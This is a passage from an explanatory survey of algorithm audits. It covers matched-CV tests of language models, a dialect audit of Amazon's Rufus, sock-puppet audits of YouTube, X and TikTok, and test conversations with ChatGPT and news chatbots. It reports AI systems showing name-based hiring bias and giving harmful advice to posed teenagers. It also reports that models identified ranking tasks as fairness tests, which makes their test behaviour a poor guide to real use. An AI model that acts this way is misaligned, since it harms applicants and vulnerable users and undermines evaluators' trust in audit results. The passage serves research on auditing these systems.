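Facebook could also have argued that the advertiser's request caused the skew, because Imana and colleagues had asked it to find people likely to act on the advertisement, as most employers would. They repeated the test with the "reach" setting, which asks Facebook to show the advertisement to as many people as possible. The skew shrank but remained significant in seven of nine runs.

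The design depends on pizza delivery and grocery delivery requiring the same skills, which seems a reasonable assumption. The test doesn't identify what the software had learned. For example, women may have clicked more often on Instacart's earlier advertisements, which would reflect their preferences rather than their qualifications.

### Language models that read CVs

Auditors have run more matched-input tests on language models than on any advertising platform, because a script can send thousands of CVs in a day. Their results conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several earlier audits. In one, models gave their least favourable advice to people with names associated with Black women. In another, which used 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded white and female.

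Some of the disagreement may come from the age of the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models the same test. They took 6,006 real American job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, changing only the name within a pair. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black name in 443. That gap of 2.12 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large American employers. Of the thirteen models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

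Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but their panel includes only one model from the older generation, and outputs alone can't show what caused the change. The net gaps also understate how often the answers differed between names, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total.

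Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons in advance. That many tests would produce about two false positives by chance at the 5% level, so they applied a stricter threshold, and none of the 36 met it. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data are consistent with a gap of at most about half a point. Both audits included a version of Qwen3.5, which had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger test. The 0.2-point gap is an average over five models, so one of them could still have a larger gap.

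### Invented CVs and real instructions

A bare CV and a one-line instruction look little like a real hiring process. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much this matters. In simple tests, models that had been warned against bias showed almost none. The researchers then kept the warning and added details an employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. A model that passes the simple test may therefore still treat applicants unequally once an employer has set it up.

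Prompt wording can also affect the results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite an audit in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. In their own test, models estimated a salary for each CV and generally gave higher estimates to the male versions. When the researchers supplied the whole CV but told the models to base the estimate on the name only, the gender gap widened in eight of ten cases. For GPT-3.5 in the role of an ordinary recruiter, it rose from $1,130 to $2,297. The larger figure is a poor guide to normal use because the researchers had told the model to use the name.

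Some apparent reversals come from a flaw in the test, though. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the racial gap at first seemed to change direction. They then noticed that the Black names in that part of the test had been attached to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, rewording had almost no effect. This shows how easily a test meant to change one detail can change a second. They tried only two rewordings, and only for hiring, so rewording could still matter for other prompts.

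When models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any demographic group gained or lost. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models took special care about race. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker candidates, because the models seldom described those as a test unless the question offered that answer.

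### What a name stands for

Besides race and gender, a name may also suggest education, income or citizenship, so a gap between "Emily" and "Lakisha" could be partly about class. Whether the cause is race or class may not matter much to Lakisha, who loses the interview either way, but it matters for a claim of racial discrimination and to anyone trying to fix the system.

Using many names doesn't help if all the names share the class association. Auditors can also use other signals. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. The models still treated the candidates differently, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this. But a college also signals prestige and region. The researchers' best evidence that race was involved was that the gap shrank when they suppressed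 the models' internal patterns associated with race, a test that requires more than black-box access.

Keita and colleagues changed several signals together. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the wording used to describe the candidate also differed by gender. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

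The researchers separated the effect of the name line (name, title and pronouns) from that of the wording by swapping the name lines between the male and female descriptions for 300 of the CVs. For Llama in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the male name line raised the salary by 1.33% and the male wording raised it by 2.34%, together the full gap of 3.67%. Across four models and two roles, the wording had a clear effect in all eight cases and the name line in only four. So part of the gap is a response to how the candidates were described. Real CVs may well differ in the same way, but reporting the whole gap as the effect of gender alone would overstate that effect.

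A weak signal can also be falsely reassuring. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each full CV was meant to suggest. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If a model doesn't pick up the signal, the lack of a gap is little evidence of how it treats the group.

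The salary results are compatible with the finding that newer models prefer women, since a model could recommend a woman for interview more often and still suggest paying her less. Neither audit examined how companies use the models' answers. The effect on an applicant would depend on whether a recruiter used the suggested salary as a starting point, adjusted it to a fixed pay scale or never looked at it.

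### Dialect in Amazon's shopping chatbot

People who never tell a chatbot their name still write to it in some dialect. Earlier audits compared tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard American English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that the paid translators also corrected punctuation, removed emoticons and often took out swear words. If a model responded worse to the original tweet, the reason might have been the swearing rather than the dialect.

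The researchers therefore wrote new pairs of prompts for an audit of Rufus, the chatbot in Amazon's shopping app. They started from example questions that Amazon had published and converted them into five other varieties of English with a rule-based tool built on linguists' records. They also made less formal versions, in lower case, without punctuation or with typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts in the app by hand, clearing the chat history each time. To test whether Rufus served everyone equally well, they marked each answer for factual mistakes and failures to understand the question.

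Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. Many of the errors occurred when a question left out the word "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When questions about a particular product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered 6% of them wrongly (6 of 108 prompts). Without it, Rufus failed 69% of the time (25 of 36), usually by searching for other products instead of answering.

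A result this specific is useful because Amazon can see what to fix. A tool wrote the dialect, so Harvey and colleagues describe the result as evidence of bias against text in African American English, which is not quite the same as bias against Black customers. The tool changes grammar but little vocabulary, and real speakers may write to a chatbot differently from how they talk. The audit also can't show how many of Amazon's customers leave out the verb when they type, or what they do when Rufus shows them other jackets. Some will rephrase the question, and others may give up or buy a jacket they can't machine-wash.

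## Test accounts on personalised feeds

Harvey and colleagues cleared Rufus's chat history before each prompt so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. On a feed such as YouTube's or TikTok's, the auditor wants to study the effect of the history, because personalisation adjusts the output to what a user has watched, liked and skipped. An auditor can't return an account to an earlier state and run it again with a different age or taste, so each version needs its own account. Most outside audits of feeds therefore use sock puppets, which are accounts that auditors create and control.

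### How auditors build the accounts

Auditors first register accounts, or open fresh browsers without logging in if the platform also personalises through cookies. They give each one a profile, which may include a date of birth, a location and an interest. They establish the interest in a training phase, for example by watching 100 conservative videos or liking every video about make-up. A program then uses the feed according to a fixed rule, such as always playing the next recommended video, and logs everything the platform shows, including the items it skips.

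Finally, the auditors compare the log with a control, which may be an account that differs in one respect and runs at the same time, an account with no history, or a chronological feed. Without a control, a log full of right-wing videos is hard to interpret, since it could reflect the account's own clicks, the week's news or what people upload. Platforms' terms of service usually forbid test accounts, though court rulings and EU law leave some room for research.

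### Job advertisements by gender

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used this design to study Google's advertising with a tool they called AdFisher. They opened 1,000 fresh browsers and set the gender to female in half and male in the other half on Google's Ad Settings page, where users can see and edit what Google has inferred about them. Every browser then visited 100 employment websites and collected the advertisements Google placed on the Times of India site.

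The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, and Google's advertisements change over time. They therefore ran 100 blocks of ten, assigned the genders at random within each block, and compared browsers only with others in the same block.

They also used a classifier rather than deciding in advance which advertisements to look for. They trained it on the advertisements that 900 of the browsers had received, then used it to predict the gender setting of the other 100. It was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. To check whether this could be luck, they shuffled the gender labels within blocks a million times. The classifier did as well on the shuffled labels less than once in 100,000 shuffles.

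The advertisements that best identified the male browsers were for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, the same advertisements appeared only 48 times, all to male browsers, and the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant. The original result was therefore real but depended heavily on one advertiser's campaign.

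Another of their findings was more consistent. In all four versions of the experiment, across two months and two news sites, browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse saw advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, and browsers in the control group never did. In the version they describe in most detail, the Ad Settings page listed no interests for the browsers that had visited these websites, so a user who checked it would not have learned that the visits affected the advertisements.

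Like Sweeney, Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertiser caused the gap. Ali and colleagues later avoided this problem on Facebook by placing the advertisements themselves.

### YouTube's push and the viewer's taste

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers to ever more extreme political videos. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* by training 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political groups. They estimated each video's slant on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), using the politicians and commentators followed by Twitter users who had shared it. After training, each puppet recorded its homepage and then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

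The homepages matched the training. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right puppets and a very-left video for 58% of very-left ones. But recommendations hardly became more extreme as the puppets followed them. The average slant of the like-minded videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. The share of recommendations to conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the puppets received at least one such recommendation.

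An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), made the stronger claim that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published paper reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity and instead cites the problematic channels as the reason for concern.

A puppet that always takes the recommendation shows where the recommendations lead, but not what a viewer would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this with the viewing histories of real people, taken from a panel of 87,988 Americans who let a research company record their desktop browsing. For each of 125 viewers, four accounts watched the same 60 videos that the viewer had watched. One account then continued with the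 viewer's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating the viewer and followed recommendations, by playing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

preference = partisanship of the viewer's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive result means the viewer chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The result was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and largest for those who watched the most far-right news. On average, YouTube's recommendations made what these people watched less partisan.

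In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after roughly 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The two studies conflict less than their reputations suggest. The recommendations in the first study leaned the same way as the training videos but were less slanted, which is also what Hosseinmardi and colleagues found. A feed can match a viewer's politics and still be milder than the viewer's own choices. However, the real viewers' choices reflect more than their own taste, because they picked videos from what YouTube offered them, perhaps after years of recommendations. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline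 content.

Audits have also produced conflicting results about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, partly because their centrist puppets received more right-leaning than left-leaning videos. A study with 360 logged-in accounts, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reached the opposite conclusion. Two differences between the studies could each affect the result. Haroon and colleagues' puppets were not logged in, and the two teams classified politics differently.

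### AI-driven accounts on X

Scripted accounts can also make it hard to tell what a platform is responding to. If an auditor creates a "young woman" who likes fashion and an "older man" who likes golf, their feeds may differ because of age, gender or clicks. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by having a language model, GPT-4o, decide how each account behaved while varying what the platform could see.

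The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American political types. One was a white woman under 30 in Massachusetts who had finished high school and belonged to the "Outsider Left", a young group that votes Democratic but doesn't much like the party. A language model played each persona, reading each post and choosing whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

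The plan gave each persona 80 accounts with identical instructions, in four groups of 20. One group's visible details matched the persona. Each of the others had one detail changed: the date of birth, the gender suggested by the display name, or the state the account appeared to connect from. For the woman in Massachusetts, the changed accounts had a birth date that made her 50 to 64, a man's name or a connection from California. The quantity the researchers wanted to estimate was:

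effect = E[Y | changed detail, persona p] − E[Y | original detail, persona p]

E is the average over accounts, and Y measures what the feed showed, such as the share of toxic posts. The accounts on both sides behave the same only in that they follow the same instructions. If X shows the "older" accounts different posts, the model will react to different posts, and the feeds may drift further apart. The effect includes that drift, as it would for real users.

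The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election, and recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts. Each was due to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time on the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, and half on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. Comparing the two gives the amplification ratio:

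amplification = (share of posts in For You ÷ share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

For example, 3.9% of posts in the Following feed were toxic. Amplification of 39.2% means that about 5.4% of posts in the For You feed were toxic, or about three more in every 200. The For You shares in the table are calculated from the Following shares and the amplification figures.

| Type of post | Share in Following | Share in For You | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
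|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The For You feed contained more right-leaning posts for both political groups. It also contained more toxic posts, but only for the left-leaning personas. The 95% confidence interval for toxic posts overall is wide, from 14% to 70%.

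These figures describe what changes when a user switches feeds, which isn't quite the same as the effect of X's ranking. The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A left-leaning persona follows mostly like-minded accounts, so almost any wider selection of posts would probably contain more right-leaning ones, especially in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. The ratio can't separate that effect from a preference built into the algorithm.

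The accounts also behaved less like people than their personas suggest. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and ignored 37%. In about 243,000 decisions, they followed an author 13 times. Few people read the replies to more than half of the posts they scroll past, and X may treat opening replies as a sign of interest. If the left-leaning personas often opened the replies to posts that angered them, this could have contributed to the toxic posts they received later. Comparisons between ages or genders are safer, because the accounts in each group had the same unusual habits.

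### Why some of the subgroup results must be false

To measure the effect of the visible details, Morosini and colleagues subtracted the share of each type of post in Following from its share in For You, and compared this difference between accounts. They first pooled all 14 personas and tested each of the three details against six types of post (the five in the table plus posts from authors with many followers). Two of the 18 results were significant at the 5% level. The difference for toxic posts was 0.8 percentage points higher for accounts with an older age, and the difference for polarising posts was 1.6 points lower for accounts in more urban states. Gender had no significant effect.

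Two significant results out of 18 are weak evidence. At the 5% level, a test gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no effect. The chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 60% for 18 tests. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among reported results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m. For either result to remain significant, the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.003 or the second smallest below about 0.006. They were 0.024 and 0.031, so neither result remained significant.

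As with the net gaps in the CV tests, opposite effects could cancel out in the average, so the researchers also estimated each effect separately for each persona. Of the 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 results, 26 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 13, so perhaps half of the 26 are false positives, and there is no way to tell which from the results alone.

Twice the expected number suggests that some effects are real, but the tests are not independent. Each persona's unchanged accounts serve as the comparison for 18 results, so a few unusual accounts in that group could produce several false positives at once. A joint test is a better check because it tests, for each type of post, whether all 42 effects (14 personas times three details) could be zero. The joint tests rejected this for all six types, even after correction. X's feed therefore probably did respond to age, gender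 or location for some kinds of user. The audit can't reliably identify which kinds, and Morosini and colleagues present this part as exploratory.

The result is hard to use as evidence of discrimination because a regulator would need to know which group received worse treatment, and the study had too few accounts per persona to tell. Adding accounts to the same 14 personas would help more than adding new personas with 20 accounts each. An auditor could also run one experiment to find a promising subgroup and a second, with new accounts, to test only that subgroup.

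### Advertising to minors on TikTok

An audit can take its comparison from a law. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. If a make-up brand pays an influencer directly, the resulting video falls outside the ban. *The DSA's Blind Spot* tested how TikTok treats both kinds of promotion.

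The researchers created four pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany. Each pair had one account for a minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and interest. After a day of training, the accounts ran for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, with both accounts in a pair online at the same time. They watched, liked and bookmarked videos about their interest and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped the pair interested in politics because its videos were too hard to label. TikTok showed the remaining six accounts 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classified 1,346 as advertising.

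In the table, "formal" advertisements are those that TikTok was paid to show. "Other promotions" are paid partnerships and brands' own promotional videos, most of which were not labelled as promotions.

| Account | Formal advertisements | Formal, matching its interest | Other promotions | Other, matching its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 1 (5%) | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 2 (33%) | 240 | 154 (64%) |
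| Fitness, minor | 0 | – | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 3 (43%) | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

Some topics are common on TikTok whatever a user likes, so the researchers subtracted a baseline. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of other promotions were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors. They call the difference, 86 percentage points, the profiling effect. For other promotions, the effect ranged from 84 to 93 points among the minors and from 60 to 87 among the adults. For the adults' formal advertisements, it was only 10 to 16 points.

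The three minors saw only 28 formal advertisements between them. This small number supports the researchers' conclusion that TikTok complies with the ban, but it also means the evidence on profiling is thin. For the gaming account, the profiling effect was 33 points and nominally significant, but it rested on three advertisements out of seven.

The result for other promotions is much clearer, though it doesn't show that anyone aimed them at children. TikTok's recommendation system can handle an unlabelled promotion like any other video, so an account that likes every beauty video will also get beauty promotions, as the adults' accounts did. This hardly matters for the researchers' legal argument, since the minor receives advertising selected according to her behaviour whether or not anyone aimed it at children.

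The statistical tests overstate what the audit can establish about minors in general, because they treat every advertisement as a separate observation. All 148 promotions in the first row went to one account. Datta and colleagues had rejected analyses that treat advertisements as independent, and compared many separate browsers instead. The audit used only one minor per interest, so it can't show how much another 16-year-old's feed would differ. An effect of more than 80 points for all three minors is unlikely to be a quirk of one account, but smaller differences might be, such as the one between the beauty minor's 92% and her adult counterpart's 64%.

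### Lost accounts and changing feeds

Platforms lock or suspend accounts that they take to be automated, and some accounts never get through registration. The audit of X planned 1,120 accounts but deployed only 826, an average of about 15 per group instead of 20. Half of these were active for 12 days or fewer. Such losses make estimates less precise, and they also bias the comparison if they depend on the detail under study. For instance, if X locked the most active of the "older" accounts but not of the "younger" ones, the two groups would no longer behave alike. Morosini and colleagues checked for this and found that the groups stayed active for similar periods, between 12.8 and 13.4 days on average.

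Findings also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat several earlier audits of the platform. The researchers had to keep modifying their code as TikTok changed, and their overall findings differed significantly from the original ones. The earlier studies had also released little of their material, which made them harder to repeat and meant that different results could come from differences in method as well as changes to TikTok.

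One remedy is to repeat the experiment throughout the period of interest. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) started new accounts in three states every week for 27 weeks before the election. They trained most of the accounts on Democratic or Republican videos and left some untrained as a control. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The gap between the parties stayed roughly stable over the campaign, so one unusual week can't explain it.

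That audit lost accounts too. Its design allowed for 567 runs, at 21 new accounts a week, and 323 succeeded. The researchers could classify only videos with an English transcript, about a quarter of all recommendations. Likes, views and follower counts did not explain the skew, but the researchers could not determine whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

Test accounts measure exposure, not how people respond to it, however long they run. A real viewer may scroll past a toxic post, argue with it or close the app, and any of these would change what the platform shows next. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments in which people chose videos from either slanted or balanced sets of recommendations. It reports that the slanted sets did little to polarise them in the short term.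 Researchers have also run experiments with real users of X.

The TikTok audit calls the beauty account's feed a documented route to harm because other studies link appearance-related advertising to poor body image among teenage girls. Those studies are a good reason for concern, but the 16-year-old in the audit was a program, so the audit can't show whether a girl with the same feed would have noticed the promotions, bought anything or felt worse about her looks.

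## Test conversations with chatbots

Auditors can study a feed with an account that only scrolls, but a chatbot produces nothing until someone types, so its auditors have to write the user's messages. In a test conversation, the auditor poses as a particular kind of user, sends messages that such a user might send, and grades the replies against a standard. Unlike a matched-input test, a test conversation often has no second version to compare with, so the result depends heavily on what the auditor asked and what counted as a pass.

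### From a worry to a pass mark

To test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to troubled teenagers, an auditor has to turn "troubled teenager" into specific people with specific messages, and "dangerous advice" into something that two graders would both recognise. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a simple version of such a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as three invented 13-year-olds and discussed self-harm, eating disorders and drugs with ChatGPT. They used 20 prompts for each teenager, fixed in advance, and the advice was harmful about half the time.

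Fixed prompts let an auditor repeat the test on another product, or on the same product after an update. But they can't react to each reply as a real teenager would. Auditors can instead give testers a character and a backstory and let them improvise, which is closer to a real conversation but harder to repeat.

The pass mark specifies what a reply must contain and what share of the replies must contain it. Auditors should set both before they read any replies, because it is easy to count a disappointing answer as a failure afterwards.

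### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that switch on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so it had an unusual opportunity to run the same prompts again after the launch. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which the Institute published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and the rest from after.

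One part of the audit tested whether ChatGPT directs a teenager in crisis to help. The Institute wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply offered. These are the results for the 201:

| What the reply offered | Before launch | After launch |
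|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74% figure. A reply counted as a miss if it offered none of the three resources, even if it urged the teenager to tell a parent, so many parents would find some of the misses reasonable. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice after the launch sound, and in some areas better than before.

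The pass mark was 95% for each of five severe harms. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect impaired reality, as in psychosis or mania. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered at least one resource, both before and after the launch, which would have passed if the mark had been 85%. Any such threshold is a judgement about how many misses are tolerable, so readers need to know the percentage as well as whether the chatbot passed.

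It is less certain that the teen mode made things worse. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts out of 201, which could be noise. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, but the Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two explanations, because a change in the model would probably have affected adults too.

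Before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards only 13% did, a drop that is also too large to be noise. Without asking, ChatGPT is less likely to find out how urgent the situation is.

Several protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for help hiding her behaviour from her mother, ChatGPT declined and told her to involve her mother and see a paediatrician. The study features were weaker. With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments that testers gave it, though it usually reminded them that the mode was available.

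### Why no alert came

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers played four characters in crisis. One was a 13-year-old who asked for help hurting herself and, when ChatGPT refused, presented the request as a school project and then as a cooking question. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent's account received an alert.

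The main set of mental-health tests ran for weeks and produced four alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

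OpenAI gave the Institute a different explanation, saying that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and added this to its help page. The Institute checked its records and found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), a member of the Institute, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the failures continued well beyond three hours.

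The accounts linked for longer count against OpenAI's explanation, but the Institute doesn't say how many there were. The Institute's own explanation is also doubtful, because the accounts that produced alerts had been linked for longer as well as having longer histories. The Institute dates one alert to 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it had days of history rather than weeks. For a clearer test, testers could link new accounts, leave them idle for a day and then disclose a crisis. With another set of accounts, they could ask homework questions for a few weeks before disclosing a crisis, since the Institute suspects that a teenager with that kind of history would be no better protected.

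OpenAI also disputed other findings in *Not safe for kids*, according to Fried (2026). The Institute had registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts that pointed to a much younger user, including statements that the user was 13. ChatGPT never moved these accounts into the teen mode. OpenAI replied that its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old who gives a false age may spend at least a week without the full teen protections, but it was too short to show whether the system still fails after two weeks.

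The Youth AI Safety Institute's funding bears on its independence. It lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and philanthropists among its funders, and states that some funders make products it tests. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, the company under test, while the OpenAI Foundation is tied to it, so the funding doesn't clearly favour one result. The Institute says it alone is responsible for its findings. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the ratings.

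### News answers graded by journalists

In the crisis test, testers mostly checked whether a response included a particular item, such as a hotline. For factual questions, experts can instead judge whether the answer is right. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, took this approach with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries to examine how chatbots handle the news.

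For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to cause mistakes. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. For accuracy, an issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

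The journalists found at least one significant issue, not necessarily a factual error, in 45% of answers. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which included citing no source or one that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. Some of these were plain errors, as when three of the chatbots named Francis as the current Pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

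The choice of products also affected the headline figure. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other products. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

Two features of the design probably biased the results in opposite directions. Broadcasters began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which may have encouraged poor citations. In one answer about the Pope, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page of Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that asked the question. The organisers also had to choose the questions early, so the set included fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly.

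The graders also had an interest in the outcome, because their employers compete with chatbots for audiences. Hiding the chatbots' names kept graders from favouring one of the four, but not from being hard on all of them. Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every issue that its journalists had marked as significant, a check that guards against undue harshness more than against leniency.

The share of BBC-graded answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC round to 37% in the second. The chatbots had probably improved, but the comparison is rough because the questions also changed and the first round used paid versions of some products.

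The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the companies had replaced the models it was based on. Newer studies use related designs but do not repeat the original. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking daily also revealed inconsistencies that a single round of questions would miss.

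NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, deliberately put 30 questions containing falsehoods from foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked such claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Spotting a known piece of propaganda is a different task from explaining how a tariff was calculated, so these results do not show that chatbots had become reliable since the EBU's study.

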